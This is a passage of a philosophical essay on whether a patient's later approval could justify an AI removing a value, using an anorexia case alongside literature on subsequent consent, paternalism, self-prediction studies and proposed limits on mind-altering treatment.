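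Some patients who seem to approve have merely stopped resisting. A man interviewed for *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* had learned that staff might hold him down and inject him if he refused medication, and said, "now I swallow the tablet and bite me tongue". He might well tick "yes" on a form that asked whether he accepted his treatment. In a study by Eriksson and Westrin, described in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, 51 per cent of committed patients and 38 per cent of voluntary patients said at follow-up that their care had violated them as a person.

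The best-known figures for eating disorders come from Guarda and colleagues (2007), who studied 139 patients in inpatient and day-care programmes. None was formally an involuntary patient, although many felt coerced. *A systematic review of the frequency, duration, type and effect* reports that about a third thought they didn't need to be admitted. *Perspectives on Involuntary Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* reports that 41 per cent of that third had changed their minds after two weeks of inpatient treatment, which is hopeful for doctors but amounts to only about 19 people.

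The same article offers two explanations for such changes. Patients may have become better able to make decisions, as about a third of those admitted with anorexia do, or they may have stopped resisting. If Hanna said after two weeks on a ward that she had needed to come in, her doctors would want to know which had happened, but they couldn't tell from her statement alone.

*Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. The women considered compulsory treatment appropriate when the illness threatened a patient's life. Because some of them were still ill, their approval is harder to dismiss as a product of treatment. It supports feeding Hanna against her will if she is close to death. It gives much less support to removing a value, because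 nobody had done that to any of these women.

### Being glad that something happened

Suppose that Hanna did say, sincerely and without pressure, that she was glad. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that this would still not be consent. Imagine that a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. You may be delighted with how things turned out and still ask him to pay for the bag. Chwang thinks that someone who consents after the event is deciding that she doesn't mind what was done to her, and giving up her claim to complain or seek compensation.

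Chwang, one of the few recent defenders of consent given afterwards, argues that consent given in advance has the same weaknesses. People can view the future too favourably, as well as the past. A patient who would have consented afterwards may die first, but a surgeon can also be misled about whether a patient consented beforehand. Chwang concludes that these problems can't make later consent worthless, since they don't make advance consent worthless.

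His distinction makes the test harder to pass than the surveys suggest, because most of them asked patients about need or benefit, not about complaints. Hanna could be glad to be alive and still think nobody had the right to alter her. But she could also give up every complaint because the AI had changed what she minds, and Chwang accepts that consent produced this way doesn't count.

### Approval that the treatment produces

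In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. He thinks they would want protection in case they became unable to look after themselves, for instance through injury or mental disturbance. They would therefore let others override a person's wishes in some circumstances, but only if those others could argue that she would accept the decision after recovering her powers of reason.

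Rawls says that the person's later acceptance is necessary but far from sufficient to justify an intervention. He imagines two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical beliefs. Against their wishes, someone subjects them to a psychological process that converts each to the other's view. In time, both conscientiously accept their new beliefs. Rawls holds that it was still wrong to convert them.

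The exchange shows that their acceptance proves little. If it justified the first conversion, it would also justify converting both of them back the next day, since they would accept that too. Both are satisfied, even though they can't both have moved closer to the truth where their beliefs contradict each other.

Rawls therefore adds two conditions. The person's reason and will must evidently have failed or be absent, and whoever intervenes must be guided by principles of justice and by what they know of her "more permanent aims and preferences". If nobody knows her aims, helpers should secure the things that anyone would want, whatever else they wanted. Without these limits, he warns, paternalism could permit "assaults on one's convictions and character" by any method likely to secure consent later.

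It is unclear whether Hanna's case meets either condition. She reasons well about most things, so a failure of reason is hardly evident. But a doctor who accepted Gough's account of tyrannical coherence might find one in the way a single desire defeats all her others. Her more permanent aims may favour the illness, as her will might on Szmukler's account. Her later gratitude doesn't help with either condition, because both concern what she was like before the treatment.

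The philosopher Rosemary Carter gave consent a larger role. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), she argued that actual consent is what justifies coercing people for their own benefit. They could consent before or after the coercion, and being disposed to consent if asked could be enough. But Carter excluded consent produced by the intervention, because otherwise an intervener could justify anything by adding something that made people agree.

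The exclusion covers too much if taken literally. Starvation makes it hard to concentrate, so a woman who had been fed against her will might approve partly because the food had restored her ability to think. The feeding would have helped cause her approval, but few people would dismiss it for that reason. John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge is easier, because being seized doesn't influence the man's opinion. A stranger who has no time to warn him pulls him back, and he approves as soon as he learns about the bridge.

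Chwang tries to draw the line by how the approval came about. In his view, brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's rational processes, whereas the man at the bridge uses his own judgement. He admits that he leaves the details vague. Food restores Hanna's judgement and the AI's change would bypass it, so his line would probably let her doctors rely on approval she gave after being fed, but not on approval she gave after the AI removed her desire. He doesn't settle the case in between, in which the AI relieves her panic and she then changes her mind about thinness by herself.

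He also suggests treating brainwashing as a change of mind and asking which of the person's opinions counts for more. He is sure it is the one she held before the brainwashing. That is surely right for a healthy victim, but the same rule would give authority to Hanna's refusal, which her illness may have produced. Another philosopher, Joel Feinberg, would follow whichever decision the person made most voluntarily. But if illness distorted the first decision and an AI installed the second, it is hard to say that she made either voluntarily.

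### Beth, Paul and a patient who wanted to be happier

Philosophers of free will have studied cases in which someone else installs a person's values. In Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a woman named Beth wakes up with another person's values and endorses them when she reflects. In one version, the values are those of the murderer Charles Manson. Beth finds nothing foreign in herself because the values she would use to judge the new ones are also new.

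Mele has since described a change for the better, which is closer to what Hanna's doctors have in mind. Paul is a selfish father. While he sleeps, someone gives him the values of Pat, a devoted father. Paul wakes up, remembers that his daughter would like to go to an expensive college, and wants to take out a loan to pay for it. Surprised, he decides that he must have grown tired of being selfish. He wholeheartedly embraces his new life, but his explanation for it is false. Hanna might similarly say, sincerely, that she had finally seen sense.

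Some philosophers give less weight to a value's history. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that if the altered Beth maliciously hurt someone, we could reasonably blame her, because her action would express real ill will, wherever it came from. Harry Frankfurt went at least as far, holding that a person is responsible for acting on a desire she endorses, however she came by the desire and the endorsement.

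If Talbert and Frankfurt are right, Hanna's new values are her own in an important sense, and people should praise her for her work as a nurse and blame her if she neglects a patient. That doesn't mean the AI was entitled to give her those values. Talbert's argument, like Dresser's about Margo, is about how to treat someone after she has changed.

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses a patient with deep brain stimulation who asked for the stimulation to be raised so that he would feel happier. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses whether the doctors or the patient should decide the level. Synofzik and his co-authors find no convincing objection in principle to stimulating people to make them happier. But they worry that a small change in the settings can turn a healthy good mood into a manic one, so doctors have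 to look at how the patient's life is going and not just at how he feels about it.

The patient was already under stimulation when he asked for more. If his doctors had agreed, he might have been even surer that the higher setting was right for him, and anyone who took his certainty as proof would have had a reason to raise the setting again. Another patient was very happy with her stimulator although it had not reduced the obsessive-compulsive symptoms it was meant to treat. Her satisfaction did not show her doctors whether the treatment had worked. With an adjustable device, doctors can at least turn the current down and ask again, as they did for the Dutch patient who chose mania.

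### An invented calculation

A calculation with invented numbers can help show when approval is evidence that a treatment was good. Here, a treatment is good if it gives the patient what she would have wanted on reflection, and bad if it doesn't. Suppose 200 patients were treated, 100 with good treatment and 100 with bad, so that before anyone asks a patient whether she approves, there is an even chance that her treatment was good.

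If 100 patients have good treatment and 100 have bad, and 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second approve afterwards, then 90 of the 120 who approve had good treatment. Hearing that a patient approves should therefore raise the probability that her treatment was good from 50 to 75 per cent. Under Bayes' theorem, we multiply the odds that the treatment was good by the ratio between the two approval rates, which here is three to one.

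Now suppose that the treatment makes 99 per cent of patients approve of it, whether it was good or bad. Ninety-nine people in each group will approve, so the ratio is one to one and the probability that the treatment was good stays at 50 per cent. More patients approve than in the previous case, but their approval is no evidence that the treatment was good. The table adds an intermediate case.

| Approve after good treatment | Approve after bad treatment | Chance that it was good if she approves | Chance that it was good if she doesn't |
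|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, the doctors learn almost nothing from approval but a great deal from a complaint. One in a hundred good treatments leads to a complaint, compared with ten in a hundred bad ones. If the AI's treatment usually made people content and Hanna still objected afterwards, her doctors should be very worried.

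The bottom row doesn't show that the treatment was bad. Doctors who were already 90 per cent sure it was good, because of what they knew about Hanna beforehand, could remain 90 per cent sure, but they couldn't count her thanks as further support. So premise 2 of the argument for treating her, that later approval is evidence of what she really wants, adds nothing to the argument when the AI has removed the desire that would have made her object.

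A hospital could choose an AI treatment that makes patients easy to please without anyone intending it. Suppose the hospital surveys patients who received different AI treatments and keeps whichever treatment they approve of most. Some treatments might score well because they help, and others because they make patients easy to please. The second kind could easily win, since a treatment that only helps will leave some patients with reasons to complain. The survey would then be useless for judging whether the chosen treatment had helped.

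Existing studies report how many patients approved of their treatment, but not how the rate differed between patients who had needed it and patients who hadn't, and there is no agreed way to tell the two groups apart. Without those numbers, we can't calculate how strongly approval supports the treatment. Still, more than a third of the European patients disapproved after three months. Ordinary hospital treatment evidently leaves people able to object to it, so their approval can be some evidence that they needed it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that can remove people's objections.

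### Would the objection condemn education too?

Teachers and parents also shape the values by which people later judge them. Chwang notes that in almost any successful upbringing, parents restrict their children and instil the values that lead the children to appreciate the restrictions. Similarly, a therapist who helps a depressed man stop despising himself can change how he judges most things, including the therapy. If approval is worthless whenever the treatment helped to produce it, a former pupil's gladness that her teacher made her learn to read may be worthless too.

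Education influences whether people later approve of it, but a bad education doesn't usually guarantee approval. Many people resent their schools, some reject the religion they grew up in, and patients leave therapists who don't help them. People are more likely to resent a bad education than a good one, so by the same calculation a pupil's gratitude is evidence that the education was good, though not very strong evidence. When an upbringing makes approval nearly certain, as in a closed cult, most people already distrust what the children say in its favour. The objection rightly counts against that kind of upbringing. Rawls likewise applies his limits on paternalism to methods of education.

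Teaching and therapy also differ from the AI's treatment in how they change people. Hanna can answer a therapist's arguments, repeat them to her sister and change her mind back. But it would be unwise to judge an influence by its method alone. *New circumstances, new values?*, an essay on AI, asks what we should think if a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing became the same thing. Conversation has been a fairly safe way to influence people partly because it so often fails, and no human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes of talking. If an AI could, its conversations would look like education and produce approval as reliably as an electrode.

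The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes the ordinary manipulation of daily life from "global manipulation", which reprograms all or most of a person's mind. For the purpose of asking Hanna's opinion afterwards, removing her desire to be thin is close to global manipulation, even though it would leave her memories, humour and affection for her sister in place. She has ranked everything else below thinness, and the AI would remove the one desire that would have led her to criticise the result. The treatment is therefore less like education than someone might think, given that it would change only one desire.

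Education is easier to defend in one respect, because small children usually have no settled opinion for their upbringing to override. They grow into their values without ever having refused them. Chwang thinks this is why their case can't be treated as a simple change of mind. Hanna, however, has an opinion and has stated it several times.

### Approval for reasons that others can check

A better reply is to accept that Hanna's approval proves little by itself and look at her reasons. Suppose a year after the treatment she explains why she is glad of it. Her bones have stopped thinning, and she has passed her first-year nursing exams. She had been sure her friends would lose interest in her if she gained weight, and they haven't. She also now thinks being thin is a silly thing to die for.

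Her doctors can check most of this by scanning her bones, looking at her exam results and talking to her friends. If her friends have stayed, Hanna was wrong about something that mattered to her before the treatment, and her refusal depended partly on that mistake. On that point she resembles Fred, who asked for the wrong box. Her doctors can't check her last reason in this way, and she holds it because the AI gave her the attitude it expresses.

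Her doctors could therefore count only reasons that are true and that she would have recognised as reasons beforehand. This works best if, before the treatment, she writes down what she expects life to be like at a healthy weight and what would make her admit she was wrong. They could later check a prediction such as "My friends will drop me", but they couldn't test "I will have become someone I despise" in the same way, because the treatment would remove the contempt along with the desire.

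However, even a long list of true reasons doesn't settle the matter. Hanna already wanted to be a nurse before the treatment, but she ranked it below being thin. Passing her exams shows that she got something she had wanted, but not that she would have given up being thin for it. An AI could also steer her toward the reasons that favour the treatment, and she would weigh them with her new values. By checking her reasons, her doctors can catch false claims about her life, but they can't learn which of the two rankings she should have.

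Doctors could listen to women who recovered from anorexia without having any value removed. If those women gave the same reasons as Hanna, her reasons would be less likely to be an effect of the AI's change. Doctors could also ask a different kind of question. In *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) asked nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, all admitted involuntarily, how they would react to meeting a person in the condition described in their own chart. Nine people are too few for a general result, but answering this question requires a judgement about what ought to be done, while answering "Are you glad?" requires only reporting a feeling. Hanna could answer it both before and after the treatment, and her doctors could compare the answers.

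If her doctors can check the reasons, though, they may not need to wait for her approval. Before the treatment, they could have told her that other patients kept their friends, and introduced her to some of those patients. If that had persuaded her, they would not have needed to remove the desire. If she had believed it and refused anyway, her later approval must come from something other than the facts. Her report afterwards is still valuable for what only she can know, such as whether meals still frighten her.

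In a discussion of Mill's bridge that the Victorian Web publishes as *Weak Paternalism*, the philosopher C. L. Ten argues that the stranger did nothing wrong even if the man condemns him afterwards, provided that the stranger couldn't have known he would. But Ten holds that the condemnation makes it wrong to interfere again. If Hanna's doctors fed her in an emergency and a month later, well nourished and thinking clearly, she told them never to repeat it, Ten's rule would require them to comply. If an AI had permanently removed her desire instead, her complaint would have no effect, because the AI would have no need to intervene again.

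## Are the errors of youth a reason for the same treatment?

The argument for treating Hanna doesn't require her to be ill. Healthy young people also want things that they would give up if they knew more and thought more clearly. Here are three more invented cases. Clara, who is 17, has vowed to enter a convent and never marry. Jonas, who is 19, has left university for a cult and given it his savings. Priya, who is 20, is studying law because her father wants her to be a lawyer.

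Suppose an AI predicts that all three will disown these commitments by the age of 40. Priya will have learned what legal work is like, Jonas will have noticed that the leader's prophecies keep failing, and Clara will have fallen in love. Priya also hopes to become someone who makes up her own mind, and that hope counts against her law degree just as Hanna's wish not to live by fear counts against her desire to be thin. By premises 1 to 4 of the argument, all three probably really want to be rid of their commitments. Only premise 5 rules out removing those commitments against their will, because it allows a helper to override a refusal only when a life is at stake. Someone who thinks that wasting a life is nearly as bad as losing it might want to relax that condition.

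### What children will come to welcome

Parents override their children's wishes every day, and most people think they should. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo), in *Paternalism* (1972), starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict people's liberty only to protect others. Mill applied this principle only to people "of ripe years". Dworkin treats a parent's restrictions as a wager. A small child can't yet reason well enough to see why she should go to school, so her parents bet that she eventually will. For Dworkin, her later approval justifies the restriction, even if she doesn't approve now.

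*Dworkin's Argument*, a set of course notes, describes the bet slightly differently, as one that children would agree if they were fully rational. The difference matters for an AI because nobody can ask the fully rational child, whereas a daughter who grows up can tell her parents that they lost the first bet. An AI that removed Clara's vow would also be betting on a result it had arranged itself.

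Dworkin extends paternalism to adults in a limited range of cases, including decisions that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible". Hanna's refusal to eat fits that description, unlike Priya's law degree. But permanently removing a desire fits it too, so anyone who relies on this standard has to apply it to the treatment as well.

Yudkowsky's suggestion that a six-year-old might have to grow to 18 before choosing what to become offers more limited support. It would delay the child's choice, but she would still do the growing herself. The equivalent for Clara would be a rule making her wait some years before taking permanent vows, and Catholic orders already make candidates wait. An AI that gave her the wishes of a 40-year-old would be different, because she would not have developed those wishes herself.

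### Parfit's fourteen-year-old

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and looked after it better. Yet she loves the child she has and doesn't regret her choice, and Parfit thinks this is reasonable of her.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks whether such a girl could use her future gladness as an argument beforehand: "If I conceive now, I'll be glad I did, so I should." Her prediction is true, and her gladness will not be a mistake, but she still ought to wait. Explaining why is harder, because people often reason well in this way. For example, Harman once chose to work on her paper instead of seeing a film because she knew she would be glad of it the next day.

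The reasoning seems to rely on the principle that if you will reasonably prefer something later, when you are no worse placed to judge it, you should prefer it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, since beliefs are meant to be true and the truth doesn't change while you wait. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love. At 30, the mother loves a particular child and can't wish he had never been born, even if she admits that things would have gone much better had she waited. Her attachment keeps her from regretting the choice, but it doesn't make the choice any wiser. At 14 she has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason for her preference.

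She would be glad if she waited, too, because she would love the child she had in her twenties. She also can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her more glad. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely enough money to support the family. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child and would be more intensely glad to have had it than she could ever be to have been prudent.

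Another reason to distrust such predictions, besides love for another person, is that someone may be glad because she can't identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves, which would make her tougher and more respectful of authority and would lead her to value both traits. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority, and she doesn't think her later approval gives her a reason to enlist. Hanna might likewise be grateful for treatment because she could no longer imagine being the woman who refused to eat, even if her gratitude were reasonable and the AI did nothing to produce it.

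This also undermines the case for removing youthful commitments. Suppose the AI removes Clara's vow, and by 40 she has a husband and two daughters. She is glad that she never entered the convent, but she would be glad even if the convent would have suited her better, because she can't wish her daughters away. If she had kept the vow, she might have been just as glad of being a nun. Her gladness therefore doesn't show that the vow was an error. Rawls's two converts, who each came to accept the other's beliefs, were in a similar position.

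Harman discusses a stricter test, on which you should do something if you would be glad you did it and would regret not doing it. None of her examples refutes this test, though she has doubts about it. Jonas's case may well pass, because he will be glad if he leaves the cult and will probably be sorry by 40 if he stays. Clara's case fails if she would have been content as a nun.

Premise 2 of the argument for treating Hanna likewise refers both to her approval of the change and to her regret at having gone without it. But Harman's test concerns the regret a person would actually feel. If Hanna survived for years without treatment and went on valuing thinness, she might never regret having kept the desire. In that case she would fail the test, as Clara does, and her doctors would need another reason to treat her.

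### How well people foresee their own change

Before predicting anyone's reflective wishes, an AI could ask Clara what she expects to want in ten years. Some evidence suggests that she would underestimate how much she will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a popular television show. In the first study, 7,519 people completed a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer it either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years. They compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, matching 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds, 19-year-olds with 29-year-olds, and so on.

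At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The team found the same for how much people valued things such as security and success, and for preferences such as their favourite kind of music. For values and preferences, the gap was larger among younger people. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay only $80 to see a band today that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

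Nobody followed these people for ten years, and Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the older group may have misremembered what they used to be like. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a separate survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 would mean no change, the two measurements agreed at 0.52. In the original study, remembered and current personality agreed at 0.51, and predicted and current personality at 0.65. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little, although the survey used a different questionnaire.

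Jarrett also notes that someone may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Clara might become either shyer or more outgoing, her best single guess is that she will stay as she is. The researchers partly dealt with this by asking 1,163 people only how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and found the same gap. Jarrett's objection to the concert study is harder to answer. People know what their old favourite band has done since, and may have gone off it because of its later albums.

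Later studies compared people's predictions with what happened to them. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of the American survey, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 people rated their lives from 0 to 10. Only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) analysed data from the same survey and concluded that people do underestimate how much their satisfaction will change.

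Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, then confirmed that people's ratings moved by 0.97 points on average, more than the 0.82 they had expected. The two results are compatible because the people who expected too little change were a minority but outnumbered those who expected too much. We can't infer much about Clara from either result, since the gap was absent among people in their thirties and this analysis included nobody younger.

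The participants closest to her age were American students. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 of them for a year and another 203 for four months around graduation. The average age in both groups was about 22. On average, the students changed more than they had predicted, and they were especially bad at foreseeing changes for the worse. In the first group, the students whose personality scores fell had expected their scores to rise by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, but they dropped by 12.

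Some of this apparent change is probably noise, because people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice. The underestimate did not clearly appear on the longer of the two personality questionnaires, which gave more repeatable scores. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* offers a different reason for caution. Adults aged 18 to 40 said they had become more open and outgoing but expected no further change in either trait. That forecast was sensible for openness, which tends to rise until adolescence and then level off.

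Still, people do seem to think personality is more fixed than it is. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, those traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more.

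So if Clara says she will never change her mind, the AI shouldn't give her forecast much weight. But the studies measured how much people change, not whether they change for the better. Of the students whom Molouki and colleagues followed for a year, about half improved on the personality measure and half declined. A woman of 40 who laughs at her youthful vow may have become wiser or more cynical. She may also be wrong to think she has finished changing, since Quoidbach and colleagues found the same tendency at every age they studied. If older selves always had authority over younger ones, the AI would also have to put her wishes at 60 ahead of her wishes at 40.

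Ten years of ordinary life also differ from the reflection that extrapolation requires. Clara might abandon her vow because she understood it better, or because she moved to a city where nobody else was religious. An AI's prediction of only the result would not show which had happened.

### Youth compared with illness

Hanna is starving, and she panics when a meal arrives. Clara is happy with her vow, and Priya finds land law dull but is hardly suffering. If Jonas is miserable, the cause is probably how the cult treats him, and his family can try to get him out without changing what he wants.

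Illness also takes away abilities that a person had or would normally have, while young people lack some abilities because they are still acquiring them. Starvation makes it harder for Hanna to concentrate, and her fear stops her from doing things she could do at 19. Doctors can hope to return Hanna to roughly the state she was in during her ten months of recovery, but Clara has no earlier, healthier state to return to. The AI would have to choose one of Clara's possible futures and treat it as her normal condition.

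Youth ends by itself, whereas anorexia may last for decades or kill the patient. This is probably the most important difference, because it means that Clara's parents can usually wait. Not all illness is like Hanna's, though. People with bipolar disorder typically recover between episodes, so their doctors can often wait and ask them then.

Some youthful errors have lasting consequences. Jonas may never get his savings back, and Parfit's girl will be a mother for the rest of her life. These are good reasons for minimum ages, waiting periods and laws that let people cancel contracts they signed too young. Such rules prevent or delay the harmful step and leave the desire alone. Even if Jonas's cult were planning a mass suicide, the police could stop it without changing what anyone wants.

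If illness and youth differ in these ways, then Hanna's extrapolated preferences are a smaller part of the case for intervening than they first seemed. An AI might be equally sure that Clara and Hanna would each disown their present desires, yet the case for intervening is much stronger for Hanna because she is suffering and may die. Those facts justify keeping her alive, but they justify changing her values only if no milder intervention would work.

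Youth and illness can also overlap. Anorexia often begins in the early teens, and Hanna's desire to be thin may go back to her loneliness at 15. Her age at the time gives her doctors little additional reason to remove the desire, because most people form some of their deepest values at about that age, including values they are right to keep.

### Whether an edited mind has learned anything

One way Yudkowsky says he could help Fred is to let him open the wrong box, so that he learns to choose more carefully. Yudkowsky made a large mistake himself at 16, when he believed that to create a friendly AI he only needed to build a very powerful self-improving system and let it run. He didn't admit there was a problem until he was 20, and he then began looking for ways to correct an AI whose programmers had got its goals wrong. If someone had deleted the belief when he was 16, he would have been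 spared four years of error, but he might not have understood what was wrong with it.

Suppose the AI removes Jonas's desire to stay in the cult, and he goes home that evening. If he had left after five years of growing doubt, he would have learned how the recruiters flattered him and how it felt to stop asking questions. Without those lessons, he is still as trusting and lonely as when he joined, and he could join another cult within a month. The AI would then have to remove that desire too, or make him less trusting in general, which would change far more of him than the original plan.

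A defender could reply that the AI should add the lessons when it removes the desire. People learn a great deal without first-hand experience, as when a child learns that stoves are hot without being burned. If the AI gave Jonas accurate knowledge of how cults recruit, he would be better protected than many people who had never joined one. This reply is fair when the lesson consists of facts, but the AI could first tell him those facts in conversation, as with Hanna, and see whether they changed his mind.

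At 40, Clara might prefer her life outside the convent mainly because of her husband and daughters, not because she has learned a lesson the AI could have taught her earlier. By Harman's reasoning, that preference is reasonable only for a woman who has them. If the AI gave Clara the preference at 17, she would turn down the convent for the sake of a husband and daughters she didn't yet have.

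## What limits on such treatment have been proposed, and do they hold?

Unlike Clara, who has time to find out what she will want, Hanna may die while her doctors wait. Some people would let doctors or an AI change a patient's desires in a case like Hanna's, within certain limits. A limit answers the main objection to treating her if it bases the decision on something that neither her illness nor the treatment produced.

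### Consent given while well

Hanna's wishes during her ten healthy months come closest. Suppose that at 19 she had signed a self-binding directive requesting not only food but also that an AI remove her desire to be thin if she fell ill again and other treatment failed, even if she objected at the time. When she signed, she was eating normally and nobody had altered her brain. The illness might still have influenced her, since fear of a relapse can lead someone ten months into recovery to sign almost anything. But a clinician could ask her about that fear when she signed and each time she renewed the directive.

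Hanna would need to specify the method as well as the result. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have preferences about how their preferences form. She might have wanted never to think about her weight again, but to get there through therapy so that she would understand how she had done it.

The same paper observes that defining a person's idealised preferences means choosing conditions, such as full information and time to ponder, that the person may not agree with. For example, some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. An AI that predicted what Hanna would want on reflection would have to choose the conditions for her, whereas in a directive she could choose them herself, for instance by asking her doctors to consult her after a month of regular meals, with her sister in the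 room.

This limit would exclude everyone who has never been well, as well as the actual Hanna, who asked only to be fed. Permanence is also a problem, because revoking a directive wouldn't restore a desire that an AI had already removed.

### Restoring capacity and then asking

Hanna's doctors could instead use the AI only to make her able to decide. It would calm her panic at meals and reduce her preoccupation with weight until she could think about other things, while food reversed the effects of starvation. The AI would then stop, and her doctors would ask whether she wanted anything else changed and accept her answer.

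Those treating the patient would have to choose the stopping point before they began. Otherwise they could treat every refusal as a sign that she still lacked capacity and continue until she agreed. They might require that she can describe an ordinary day at a healthy weight without breaking off in panic, and that she can sometimes act against her desire in small matters, as Gough's account of autonomy suggests. The standard should be no higher than the one they apply to a patient who refuses dialysis, because many healthy people would fail a stricter one.

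This partly answers the objection. Hanna would give her answer after treatment, so the treatment would have helped to cause it, but it needn't have determined which answer she gave. Her doctors could check by looking at other patients. If a hundred women had the treatment and all of them then asked to lose their desire to be thin, the doctors couldn't tell whether they had all wanted that underneath or the AI had done more than restore their capacity. The doctors should be reassured if a few women refused.

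Someone would still have to decide what counts as a symptom, though Hanna's panic is an easy case because she doesn't defend it. The drawback is that her doctors would begin treatment without her consent and might then have to let her die. A patient like Lucy would probably refuse again. Anyone who would overrule her then wants to replace her value and should defend doing that instead.

### Reversible and gradual change

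Suppose an adjustable implant could suppress Hanna's desire for three months and then let it return. Like the Dutch patient who chose mania, she could then compare both lives. If she gave the same answer with the implant on and off, her doctors would not have to choose between her earlier and her later wishes.

But someone has to turn the implant off, and by the third month Hanna may be eating with friends and begging her doctors to leave it on. Turning it off would then make a contented woman ill against her will, while leaving it on would let her later wishes decide after all. The doctors could commit to a date in advance, but few would want to keep that promise. They also couldn't fully return Hanna to the state in which she first refused, because she would have gained weight and would remember three months without fear, which is the experience the trial is meant to give her.

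Gradual change could give the patient some control over the treatment. In psychotherapy, a patient can accept some changes, resist others, or stop attending. An AI might imitate this by weakening Hanna's desire by a tenth each month and asking her to approve every step. But by the time she considers the fifth step, the first four have already changed her. She might approve each small loss even though she would have refused the whole series at the start. Her doctors could check each step against what she said originally, but she originally said no, so the AI would never begin.

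Gradual treatment is still safer, because patients sometimes don't notice that they have changed. Some people with brain stimulators become irritable or reckless and deny it, though their families can see it. If Hanna changed slowly, her sister could warn the doctors before the change had gone far. But a severely underweight patient may not be able to wait ten months. Both precautions make most sense for a patient who has agreed to try the treatment. If she refuses, Yudkowsky's preference for heeding warnings over instructions still supports feeding her rather than changing what she wants.

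### Change through reasons she can examine

A stricter limit would let the AI change Hanna's mind only by talking to her. It could show her bone scans and introduce her to women who have recovered. If she changed her mind, she could retrace the steps from her old wishes to her new ones and go back if she found a mistake. This answers the objection well for patients whom the AI persuades honestly. But Hanna has already heard her doctors' reasons, so she may starve while the AI looks for better ones.

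Whether her doctors should accept that drawback depends partly on whether altering a person's brain directly is worse than persuading them. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think the law should protect minds as it already protects bodies. They proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from manipulation and from severe interference by the state or anyone else (Douglas and Forsberg 2021).

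Douglas's 2026 book *Protecting Minds* defends a similar right. He argues that it best explains what is wrong in a range of cases, and that people who own themselves must own their minds. The right protects people against some changes to their mental states made by processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. The most obvious violation is physically altering someone's brain, without her consent, to change her mental states. Removing Hanna's desire would be a clear example. But Douglas thinks that subliminal images and the conditioning built into some computer games can also violate the right, so a chatbot could violate it without physically altering anyone's brain.

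Other ethicists care about how much the patient has to do. Someone in cognitive behavioural therapy has to practise, whereas an implant can stop a tremor without effort from the patient. Neurofeedback, in which patients watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to change it, lies in between. If a treatment needs no effort, a patient can't resist it by declining to cooperate, so doctors can impose it on her against her will. These ethicists would allow such treatment with informed consent and counselling, which would help willing patients but not Hanna.

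On the opposing view, only the effects matter. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) discusses Neil Levy's principle that we should treat interventions inside and outside the head alike unless we can find an ethically relevant difference between them. Someone who thought only effects were relevant could argue that if conversation and an electrode would leave Hanna with the same desires, memories and risks, the choice between them is a matter of convenience. The philosopher David DeGrazia moves toward this view. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of this debate, quotes his warning against exaggerating the value of freedom, because moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is.

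Levy's principle seems right about location, since a pill can help someone reason and a chatbot can manipulate her. But even someone who cares only about effects has a reason to prefer persuasion. If the AI is wrong about what Hanna would want, she might hear its arguments and reject them, which would give her doctors a chance to learn of the mistake, whereas an electrode would change her anyway.

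Many people also feel that the method matters. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, found that the public was significantly more troubled by drugs meant to make people more moral than by other methods with the same aim. This reaction may not extend to treating illness, since many people who would refuse a morality pill accept antidepressants.

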